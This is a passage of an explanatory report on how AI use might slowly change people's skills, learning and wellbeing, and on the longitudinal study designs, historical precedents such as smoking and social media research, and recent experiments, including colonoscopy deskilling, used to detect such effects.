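# Long-term effects of AI use on people and the studies needed to detect them

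## Why do some effects of AI on people take years to appear?

AI became an everyday tool after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. People now use chatbots and related tools to study, write, program, look things up and talk through personal troubles. Some effects appear immediately, such as finishing a report an hour early or copying a wrong fact into it. Others, if they happen at all, would build up over years. For example, programmers who hand their coding to AI may gradually lose the ability to code (deskilling), and students who let AI do their exercises may never learn the skills the exercises teach (missed skill acquisition). AI use could also slowly change what people believe, whom they turn to for company, which careers they follow and how many decisions they leave to machines.

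To observe change of this kind, researchers need longitudinal studies, which measure the same people or organisations repeatedly. How long such a study must run depends on the effect's latency, which is the time between the start of an exposure and the first detectable effect. An exposure, a term from epidemiology, is anything that might affect a person, such as asbestos dust, a diet or a chatbot. Latency depends partly on the effect and partly on how it is measured, because a precise test can detect a change years before a crude one does.

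### Four causes of delay

The simplest cause is that exposure accumulates. Gardening without sun cream for one afternoon does little lasting damage to the skin, but the damage builds up over forty summers. *A structured approach to hypotheses involving continuous exposures over the life course*, an epidemiology methods paper, represents the accumulated dose as the area under the curve of exposure over time. Someone who uses a chatbot for half an hour a day accumulates about 1,800 hours of exposure in ten years. A four-week trial at the same rate adds up to 14 hours, less than 1% of that.

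The timing of an exposure can matter as much as its amount. A child who moves abroad at five usually grows up with the local accent, while the parents usually keep their old one. Epidemiologists call a window of early development a critical period if an exposure does irreversible damage only during that window. Exposure during a sensitive period also has lasting effects, but there is some scope to modify or even reverse them later in life. *Life course socioeconomic position and cognitive aging in later life*, a review that defines both terms, describes the empirical support for critical periods as weak. There are still clear cases. In a randomised trial cited in *A life course approach to reproductive health*, folic acid prevented defects of the neural tube (the embryo's future brain and spinal cord) when women took it around conception but not when they took it later in pregnancy.

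Nobody has shown that AI use has a critical period. But people do much of their practising during school and job training, and *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. Young people may also get less practice at handling emotions. In *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (KJZZ, 2026), the developmental psychologist Anne Maheux suggests that chatbots ease young people's distress in the moment but keep them from learning to handle ordinary stress. If she is right, some of the harm would not appear until adulthood.

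Accumulation and timing fit into one formula. Let $x(a)$ be a person's exposure at age $a$, and let $w(a)$ be how much exposure at that age counts. The total effect is then

$$\sum_a w(a)\,x(a).$$

If $w$ is the same at every age, only the total dose matters. If $w$ is higher in adolescence, adolescence is a sensitive period, and if $w$ is zero outside some window, the window is a critical period. *The last two decades of life course epidemiology* argues for treating both kinds of period as special cases of accumulation. Because $w$ can vary with age, trials that measure it in adults leave its value at age twelve unknown.

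AI can change a population slowly, as people who learned with it replace those who did not, even if no individual changes. Most drivers who learned with paper maps can still read them, for example, but each year some stop driving, and people who have always had satellite navigation replace them. In a profession with forty-year careers, where everyone at work today trained without AI and every newcomer trains with it, newcomers would make up 2.5% of the profession after one year, 25% after ten and all of it after forty. If their unassisted performance (how well they do the job with AI unavailable) were 20% lower, the profession's average would fall by 0.5% after one year, 5% after ten and 20% after forty. A study that followed only the people at work today would not detect this decline, because it would include no newcomers.

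Institutions and markets also change slowly. When customers begin to pay by phone, shops still accept cash for years. Banks remove cash machines one by one, and it only later becomes hard for someone who prefers cash to buy lunch. With AI, the corresponding steps might be a firm that stops hiring juniors, a university that drops a course, or a software maker that removes the manual mode. At some point the technology becomes entrenched, which means that habits, institutions or markets depend on it so much that its effects are hard to reverse.

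AI use can become entrenched before its effects on people are detectable. Suppose a loss of skill takes twelve years to detect, but hospitals rebuild their staffing around AI in eight. By the time the loss is found, few people may be left who could teach the old way. Regulators are often late as well. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, uses the term "pacing problem" for innovation that outruns both regulation and rigorous evidence, and argues that social media policy lagged behind the platforms' rise to market dominance. Legislators have moved faster on chatbots. JCOTS counts 16 American states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

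### A loss of 2% a year

A short study can miss a slow effect. Suppose regular AI use lowers people's unassisted skill by 2% a year. After $t$ years they would keep $0.98^t$ of their original skill, so they would lose about 0.15% in four weeks ($t = 1/13$) and about 18% in ten years.

Could a big enough trial detect 0.15%? In principle, yes. Take a trial that compares one group with AI and one group without it, and let test scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 15% of the average score, which is a fairly ordinary spread. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the conventional 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

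$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{15}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people, with $\delta$ in per cent. For the four-week difference that comes to nearly 150,000 people per group. For the ten-year difference it is about a dozen, on paper at least, since a real ten-year study loses participants and has to contend with everything else that happens to them. Testing everyone before and after the four weeks would cut the larger number, but the researchers would still need tens of thousands of people. They would also have to worry that participants improve by more than 0.15% merely from taking the test twice.

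The steady 2% is an assumption, and real effects may not be steady. Skill might drop by 3% in the first month, while people adjust to a new tool, and then stop falling. A researcher who extrapolated that drop over ten years would predict a severe loss that never happens. So a short trial can exaggerate a temporary effect as well as miss a slow one.

Slow effects could also be gains. A gain of 2% a year would be just as invisible after four weeks and would amount to 22% after ten years. People who use a chatbot as a patient tutor, or who ask it about a symptom they would otherwise have ignored, might benefit in this gradual way. Users report benefits more often than harms. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 30% said that chatbots help their productivity and 5% said that chatbots hurt it. For creativity, 21% said that chatbots help and 11%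 said that they hurt. But these are opinions about the present, and people may not notice such a slow change.

### What different studies can show

A single survey, or cross-section, measures everyone at one point in time. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 54% of American 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI daily said they feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that AI use may make children lonely, or that lonely children may seek out AI. Making the same survey more precise would not show which explanation is right, because it did not follow the children over time.

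In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the same questions each time but survey new people. Common Sense Media plans to do this with new groups of children in coming years. The method suits population trends, including those caused by younger people replacing older ones, because each new sample includes young people who have just reached the right age. But it measures only net change. If the share of users rises by 16 percentage points, 16 people in every hundred may have started and none stopped, or 26 may have started and ten stopped. Researchers studying what happens to people who give up AI need to tell those cases apart.

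A panel study can do so, because researchers question or test the same sample at regular intervals, called waves. A cohort study also follows the same people, but chooses them because they share a starting point. Kaye, Hardy and O'Neill (2021), in *Analysing longitudinal data*, give the typical example of people born in the same year; people who enter a profession together would also qualify. (*Observational design*, a statistics teaching page, also counts repeated cross-sections as longitudinal studies and calls them "trend studies".) With a panel or a cohort, a researcher can check whether loneliness rose before or after the heavy chatbot use began. This rules out some explanations but not all, since a divorce in the family might increase both. With a single cohort, it is also hard to separate the effects of ageing from those of improving AI, because the members grow older as AI improves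 and there is nobody of another age to compare them with.

The longer a study follows people, the fewer people it tends to include. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes two studies that the British communications regulator runs side by side: a yearly survey, most recently of 7,533 adults, and a set of long home interviews with about 20 people, which began in 2005. More than half of the 20 have taken part for at least 15 years. Interviewers can learn from them how a habit formed and what it replaced, but 20 people are far too few to estimate how common the habit is.

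In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI. The two groups are then alike on average in every other respect, including those that nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them beyond what chance would produce is AI's effect. This is the most direct way to measure that effect, but it works only for the length of the trial and for people whom researchers can assign. Few parents would let a coin toss decide whether their child grows up with AI. Randomising individuals also misses the slow adjustment of markets. If employers stop hiring trainees, for example, both groups are affected, so comparing them does not reveal the change. To study effects over a decade, researchers therefore rely heavily on panels and cohorts, with statistical methods to separate AI's effect from everything else. They must also wait for the decade to pass, because adding researchers or computers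 does not shorten the time people take to grow up.

All these designs work better if researchers have a baseline, a measurement taken before an exposure begins or becomes heavy, to compare with later results. If a study enrols heavy AI users in 2027 and finds that they write poorly without help, researchers cannot tell from that finding alone whether those users ever wrote well.

### How many people remain unexposed

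Baselines are getting harder to collect as more people use AI. In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question changed between the two surveys. The yearly figures for ChatGPT alone, from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), show how its use has spread by age. The wording of that question also changed in 2026, so the most recent change in use is less certain than the earlier ones.

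| US adults who ever use ChatGPT (%) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 33 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| Ages 30–49 | 21 | 27 | 41 | 55 |
| Ages 50–64 | 13 | 17 | 25 | 37 |
| Ages 65 and over | 4 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| All adults | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |

AI use in Europe looks broadly similar. Ofcom reports that 54% of British adults use AI tools, including 79% of those aged 16 to 24. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI (tools that produce text, images or other content) in the three months before a 2025 survey. The share ranged from 64% of the youngest adults to 7% of those aged 65 to 74.

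The half of American adults who do not use chatbots are a poor comparison group for those who do, even though many expect to remain non-users. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 67% of non-users thought it unlikely that they would start within a year. But 77% of Americans over 65 never use a chatbot, against 34% of those under 30, so comparing users with non-users largely means comparing younger people with older ones. Many non-users are also exposed to AI through search engines, since 60% of all adults read the AI summaries placed above search results. Only 24% of adults use chatbots daily, so researchers could still measure many people before their use becomes heavy.

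Common Sense Media found in March 2026 that 86% of American 9- to 17-year-olds use AI in some form and 67% have used a chatbot. A later survey, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), puts chatbot use at 36% among 9-year-olds, 55% among 11-year-olds and 73% among 13-year-olds. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports a lower figure for Britain, where 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI of any kind. The press has also reported a figure of 90% for American pupils, from a survey described in The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure deserves less weight because the foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, drew its respondents from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in its own programme.

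The evidence for younger children comes from parents. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, based on a survey from May 2025, parents reported chatbot use by 3% of children aged 5 to 7, 7% of those aged 8 to 10 and 15% of those aged 11 and 12. The last figure is much lower than the 55% of 11-year-olds who reported use themselves in 2026. Part of the gap must be growth over the year and a half between the surveys. Part is probably underreporting, since Common Sense Media notes that many parents do not know how their teenagers use AI. The true share among 5- to 7-year-olds is therefore likely to be above 3% by now, though this is still the age group in which researchers are most likely to find children who have never used a chatbot.

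## How long did it take to detect the effects of earlier exposures and technologies?

Researchers have previously had to study exposures that were already widespread. In 1950, when the first large studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared, 80% of British men smoked, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). The smoking researchers still got a clear answer within about three years of starting, whereas those who study social media have worked for much longer and still disagree about its effects.

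### Smoking

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. Among British men over 45, it became six times as common between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British public health. Doctors at first suspected that better diagnosis or car exhaust explained the rise. Two German studies from 1939 and 1943 had pointed to cigarettes, but English-speaking scientists seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. Britain's Medical Research Council held a conference on the disease in February 1947. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll carried out the study that followed. They suspected tarmac or car fumes, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*.

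Doll and Hill used a case-control design. Researchers who use this design start with people who already have a disease (the cases), find similar people without it (the controls), and ask both groups about their past. In 1950 Doll and Hill published results for 709 lung cancer patients and 709 other patients. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 men in the control group. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the cases and 622 to 27 among the controls, and the ratio between them was

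$$\frac{647/2}{622/27} \approx 14.$$

For a rare disease, this odds ratio is roughly how many times as likely smokers are to get the disease as non-smokers. The estimate of 14 is imprecise because only two of the cases were non-smokers, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Americans Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published a similar study just before. According to *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010*, Doll and Hill had not known about it.

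A cohort study would have taken much longer to collect that many cases. If one person in a thousand develops lung cancer each year, a cohort of 40,000 would have 40 cases a year and take almost 18 years to reach 709.

Doll and Hill began such a cohort anyway. In 1951 they wrote to Britain's doctors to ask about their smoking and enrolled 40,701, whom researchers followed for 50 years (*Epidemiological science and cancer control*). They chose this design partly because patients who know they are ill may remember their smoking differently from healthy people, whereas the doctors described theirs before any cancer appeared. The first results, in 1954, confirmed the link after only about three years, because the difference between smokers and non-smokers was so large that a few dozen deaths were enough to show it.

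A case-control study starts from one disease, but the researchers who followed the cohort of doctors could count deaths from every cause. By 2004 they had found that men who smoked all their lives died about ten years younger than men who never smoked, and those who stopped at 30 avoided nearly all of that loss. *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort* credits the early findings with a large influence on the decline of smoking in Britain, where fewer than 30% of men smoked by 2005.

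Both studies were quick partly because many of the patients had smoked for decades before being interviewed, so the latency period had already passed. Similar studies in 1910 would probably have found little. A case-control study of chatbots in 2026 can cover only about four years of use.

### Heart disease and Project Talent

Patients can tell an interviewer whether they smoked, but not what their cholesterol was ten years ago. Heart attacks also kill some people before anyone can interview them. So in 1948 researchers working for the US government enrolled 5,209 adults from Framingham, Massachusetts, who had no obvious heart disease, and began examining them every two years. *Genetics Analysis Workshop 16 Problem 2*, which describes the data, calls their plan to continue for 20 years unusually ambitious for the time.

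The Framingham study published its first four-year results in 1957, nine years after it began. According to *Erectile Dysfunction Is a Hallmark of Cardiovascular Disease*, a medical review, these results linked high blood pressure and high cholesterol to heart disease. Evidence on smoking followed between 1962 and 1964, and evidence on exercise in 1967, according to *Cardiac well-being indexes*. The researchers added 5,214 of the participants' children and the children's spouses in 1971, and 4,095 grandchildren in 2002. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for Alzheimer disease* uses data from the study, which began as research on heart disease, to examine inherited risk of dementia.

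Project Talent's later use was even further from its original purpose. In 1960 the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit, tested more than 360,000 high school students to learn how abilities relate to later education and work. The students are now about 80, and researchers use their old scores to study ageing. *Adolescent Cognitive Aptitudes and Later-in-Life Alzheimer Disease and Related Disorders* (Huang, Strombotne and colleagues, 2018) examined records for 85,763 of them. Women who had remembered words poorly as teenagers, and men who had scored low on mechanical reasoning, had higher odds of dementia. *Association Between High School Personality Phenotype and Dementia 54 Years Later* (Chapman, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that calm and mature teenagers were less likely to develop dementia.

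These are still correlations, but the early date rules out one explanation, because a poor memory may be the first symptom of dementia at 65 but almost certainly is not at 16. Few other studies of ageing can make this comparison because few have test scores from early life, according to *Greater Adolescent Cognitive Ability Linked to Lower Risk of Earlier Mortality* (Gruenewald, Grossman and colleagues, 2021). Project Talent also lets researchers measure change directly. *Stability of Cognitive Ability and Effect of Education Across 58 Years* (Arpawong, Huh and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,032 people's scores in reasoning, mathematics and memory in 1960 with their scores in 2018.

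### Social media and smartphones

The original purpose of the largest American study of child development, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, was to learn how drugs and alcohol affect the growing brain. NIH (2015), the US government's medical research agency, announced that researchers would enrol children at 9 or 10, before they first tried drugs, and follow them for about ten years. The announcement listed questions about marijuana, alcohol and tobacco but none about screens or social media.

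The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study recruited children from 2016 to 2018. By 2020, it had 11,750 participants and nearly $290 million in new funding, and it was recording screen time among other exposures (NIH, *Landmark study of adolescent brain development renews for additional seven years*, 2020). The American Institutes for Research, which is now preparing a century-long study of AI, describes ABCD as a $500 million project, or about $43,000 per child.

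ABCD had a proper baseline for drugs but only a partial one for smartphones, since 89% of American adolescents already owned a smartphone by 2018. Many of the children used little social media at nine, so researchers can compare their later mood with an earlier measurement. But the study has no children who grew up among classmates without phones. If phones changed friendship for everyone, including children who did not own one, comparing heavy and light users within ABCD would not detect that change.

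The American psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers have become the best-known voices in the dispute over what social media does to adolescents. According to Carr and Somers's University of Virginia guide to the debate, they agree that young Americans' mental health has worsened since about 2012 but disagree about the cause. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations. They cite seven kinds of evidence, including longitudinal studies, experiments in which people reduced their social media use, surveys of young people and companies' internal documents. In a review of Haidt's book, quoted in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers calls the claim of an epidemic caused by technology unsupported and worries that it distracts from the real causes.

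Long studies have not settled the matter:

- *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, an analysis of four yearly waves of ABCD, reports that when children's social media use rose, their depressive symptoms tended to rise a year later. Rising symptoms did not predict more use.
- In Melbourne, researchers recruited 1,239 eight- and nine-year-olds in 2012 and questioned them every year. According to *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, 6.3 more adolescents in every hundred had high depressive symptoms a year later if they used social media for over two hours a day than if they used it for under one. Estimated risks were greatest at ages 12 and 13.
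- Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms*, followed 25,629 adolescents in Greater Manchester over three yearly waves. Neither time on social media nor frequency of gaming predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression, in girls or in boys.
- *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* cites an eight-year study that also found no effect of time spent. Its own results point instead to how badly young people feel when they compare themselves with others who seem better off.

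Part of the disagreement is about what counts as small. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground*, another ABCD analysis, reports that social media and video games together explained 0.4% of the variation in children's anxiety and depression at one wave. That sounds negligible, while six extra cases per hundred sounds serious, but the two figures are about the same size. Suppose half of a group are heavy users and half have many symptoms. If use explains 0.4% of the variation, the correlation is the square root of 0.004, or about 0.06. In such a group, that means 6 more people with many symptoms per hundred heavy users than per hundred light users. (The ABCD association between social media and these symptoms also faded once the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children, so it may not reflect an effect at all.)

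Experiments have not settled the argument either. Randomised trials in which people give up social media have mostly found small short-term effects on mental health, though Haidt and Rausch dispute that they are small. Sceptics reason that quitting would help much more if social media were the main cause of the crisis. But someone who quits alone still has friends who arrange everything online. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), who are sceptics, acknowledge this limitation in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*. A few weeks without social media may also be too short to undo effects that built up over years.

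Official bodies have also drawn different conclusions from the evidence. The US Surgeon General called for further limits on children's access, while the National Academies of Sciences found that research did not show a change in adolescent health across the population. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared these reports with advice from the American Psychological Association and found that the three organisations shared less than 1% of their sources.

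The long studies so far are more consistent with social media having a small average effect, perhaps larger in early adolescence, than with it being the main cause of the decline. The effect could still be zero, or social media could have caused larger changes that affected users and non-users alike.

### What Mansfield and colleagues want AI researchers to do differently

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues at Oxford (2025) have tried to draw lessons from this dispute before the same thing happens with AI. In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, they examined 25 widely discussed reviews of research on technology and young people's mental health. They blame the inconsistent findings on vague questions, self-reported screen time, samples drawn mostly from rich countries, and studies that measured everything at a single point in time.

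Mansfield and colleagues regard hours of AI use as an even worse measure than hours of social media use, because AI will be built into most apps and can act as a tutor, a therapist or a source of fake images. They want researchers to first ask young people what they do with AI, then record those uses. Companies seldom share such records, but privacy laws in Britain, California and Japan entitle users to a copy of their own data, which they can donate to researchers. Mansfield and colleagues would also add AI questions and usage records to existing cohorts, including ABCD.

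They recommend drawing a diagram of causes and effects before looking at the data. For example, if family poverty might lead to both more chatbot use and depression, the diagram shows that researchers must measure poverty. Later, they would use randomised trials, where ethical and practical, to test measures such as content filters or digital literacy lessons.

Most of this is sensible, though its authors have a side in the social media dispute. One of them, Andrew Przybylski, also co-wrote the comparison of official reports. The proposed order of work is also risky, because researchers who spend years finding the right questions before they enrol anyone will lose the baseline. Doll and Hill's questions about cigarettes were fairly crude, but they were good enough to detect an effect as large as that of smoking on lung cancer.

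### Fears that faded

Some feared harms never materialised or were never detected. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred American children and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) cites her report as an early example of a panic that recurred with comic books, television, video games and smartphones.

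Orben divides the pattern into four stages. People start to worry about a new technology, usually on behalf of children. Politicians take up the worry and pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start almost from nothing and ask whether the new one is harmful as a whole. Before they have worked out which uses affect which children, another technology arrives and attention shifts to it. Orben proposes studying a specific use in a specific population and stating over what period an effect should appear.

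On this account, the fear of radio ended because television replaced it, not because anyone showed that radio was harmless. The record of past panics is therefore weaker reassurance about AI than it seems. The record is also selective, because people do not remember alarms that proved justified, such as the one over cigarettes, as panics.

Video games are a better example of a fear that researchers checked. Companies including Nintendo of America and Electronic Arts gave researchers access to play data, so they did not have to rely on players' memories. Mansfield and colleagues report that time spent playing was not meaningfully related to well-being over time. The Manchester result for gaming is consistent with this. Neither finding rules out harm to a minority, but together they make a large average effect unlikely.

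### When a quick study was enough

| Study and finding | Began | People enrolled | Published | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill, case-control: smoking and lung cancer | 1947 | 1,418 | 1950 | 3 |
| British Doctors Study: smoking and lung cancer | 1951 | 40,701 | 1954 | 3 |
| Framingham: blood pressure, cholesterol and heart disease | 1948 | 5,209 | 1957 | 9 |
| ABCD: social media and depressive symptoms | 2015 | 11,750 | 2025 | 10 |
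| Melbourne cohort: social media and depressive symptoms | 2012 | 1,239 | 2026 | 14 |
| Project Talent: teenage abilities and dementia | 1960 | over 360,000 | 2018 | 58 |

The case-control study of lung cancer was helped by the fact that the effect was huge, the disease was uncommon and easy to identify, and people could say roughly how much they had smoked. In contrast, depression in adolescents is common and has many causes, and adolescents estimate their screen time badly, so a quick study can easily mislead and even ten years of data may not settle the question. Long studies were indispensable where the important measurement had to be taken before the outcome, as with cholesterol in Framingham and test scores in Project Talent.

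Unlike Doll and Hill, AI researchers could study past exposure without relying on people's memory, because many chatbot accounts keep a dated record of what the user asked. For a rare and severe outcome, they could compare the past chats of people who suffered it with those of people who did not. They could start such a study at any time, but it could only find effects that have had time to appear. These records are much less useful for studying lost skills, because they do not show how well the user could have done the task alone.

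## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work?

To find out whether AI use has weakened a skill, researchers have to take the AI away and test what people can still do. In most of these experiments, people who had just used AI to get answers did worse than people who had worked alone. But the experiments usually lasted no more than an hour or two. Longer studies, mostly of doctors, have found less harm to skills.

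Failure to gain skills is harder to study than loss of skills. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no score from before she used it, so researchers can only compare her with similar trainees who learned without AI.

People also give up skills for good reasons. Hardly anyone now works out square roots by hand, and few people are worse off. A skill is still worth keeping if people sometimes have to work without AI, or if they need it to check the AI's work or to learn something harder. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fractions. A calculator can handle them, but a pupil who never understands them will struggle with algebra. So a lower score without AI is not necessarily a harm, and someone has to judge whether the skill still matters.

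### How help could weaken a skill

People who hand a task to AI practise it less and lose the feedback that comes with doing it. A programmer who writes her own code gets error messages, many of which point to something she has misunderstood. If AI writes the code and it runs the first time, she may never learn about the misunderstanding.

Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might also become less persistent. Somebody who is used to getting answers in seconds may find ten minutes of unaided work unusually long and turn to AI again, which makes the next attempt feel even longer. People who rarely work without AI also may not discover how much they can do on their own.

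People who let AI do their work may eventually be unable to check it. An accountant who has forgotten how a tax rule works is unlikely to notice when AI misapplies it. She may then accept more of the AI's work unread and practise even less. The studies below each test one of these steps, and none follows the same people through all of them.

### Learning with AI, then working without it

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known school trial, which involved nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only their books and notes, but 17% lower in a later exam without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of full answers. They scored 127% higher in practice than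 the pupils without AI, but about the same in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm without clearly improving learning.

Experienced workers can also fail to learn new skills when AI does the work. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

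The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging is also the skill people most need when they check code written by AI. The assistant in their study only answered questions in a chat window. They expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which can write a program with much less involvement from the programmer.

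*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for 55 students. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a second test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. But the students without AI had spent longer on the work, an average of 24 minutes compared with 16, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

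Some trials have found no loss of skill. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a round-up of randomised trials, includes one from 2023 in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Some had Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and they did no worse than the others on tests without it a week later. In another of the trials, people who had used ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on an unaided test of skill in virtual reality.

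### Do people give up sooner?

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans to test persistence as well as skill. Participants worked on a series of problems, with or without an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. Then the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had to work on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

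| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, AI group (%) | Correct, control group (%) | Skipped, AI group (%) | Skipped, control group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably much too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because people who could not do fractions could still get the answers from the assistant. If the AI group had contained the same share of such people, about 44 of them would have remained among the 185 analysed. If those 44 got 10% of the final problems right, the other 141 must have averaged about 72%, close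 to the control group's 74%.

Liu, Christian and colleagues noticed the problem themselves. In their second experiment, they tested everyone on easy fractions before introducing the AI and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They lost about the same share of each group, and the gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions.

The evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on scores. The difference in skipping was clear in the reading experiment, but in the better of the two fraction experiments it was small enough to be due to chance. Participants may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. That annoyance might have faded by the next day, but nobody tested them again later.

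### Hints, explanations and trying first

How people use AI seems to matter a good deal. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Shen and Tamkin found a larger contrast when they watched recordings of their programmers. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for programmers who asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with code, or generated code and then questioned the AI until they understood it. Averages were between 24% and 39% for those who delegated the coding, gradually began delegating it, or had the AI do their debugging. The slowest group, at 31 minutes, repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code.

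These comparisons are suggestive at best, because participants chose how to use the AI and Shen and Tamkin's groups were small, with two to seven people each. In the fraction experiment, people who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Ignoring the assistant would not have improved their skill with fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

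To avoid this problem, researchers can randomly assign how people use AI. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with essay writing in *Borrowed or kept?*. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then record at least one disagreement with the AI and rewrite the text in their own words. A second group was told to adopt the AI's text with minimal changes, and a third had no AI. About 15 to 20 minutes later, everyone wrote another essay alone, and raters scored it without knowing who had written it. People who had copied the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower on reasoning, on a seven-point scale, than people who had never had AI. Those who had written an outline first did not score lower than the people without AI.

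The outline group did several things at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the outline, the disagreement or the rewriting protected them. The researchers also struggled to keep the comparison group away from AI. They excluded 69 of its 328 members for apparently using it, although the result held when they included all 900 participants and estimated the missing scores. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it. Warnings reduced this only to about 25%.

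*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which guidance improved learning rather than just preventing a loss. The researchers randomly assigned 95 undergraduates to review construction engineering material with lecture slides only, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured way of questioning it. On a test without AI, students who used the structured method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides, while students with the assistant alone scored only 0.09 higher. The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were small. But together with the school trial and the essay experiment, this trial makes a fairly good case that people can use AI and still learn, provided they do some of the thinking themselves.

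### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence that people lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

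*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect polyps in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. If AI caused the fall, it reduced their unaided detection rate by about a fifth within a few months.

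In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed at the same time can be mistaken for effects of AI, and a lot changed here. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

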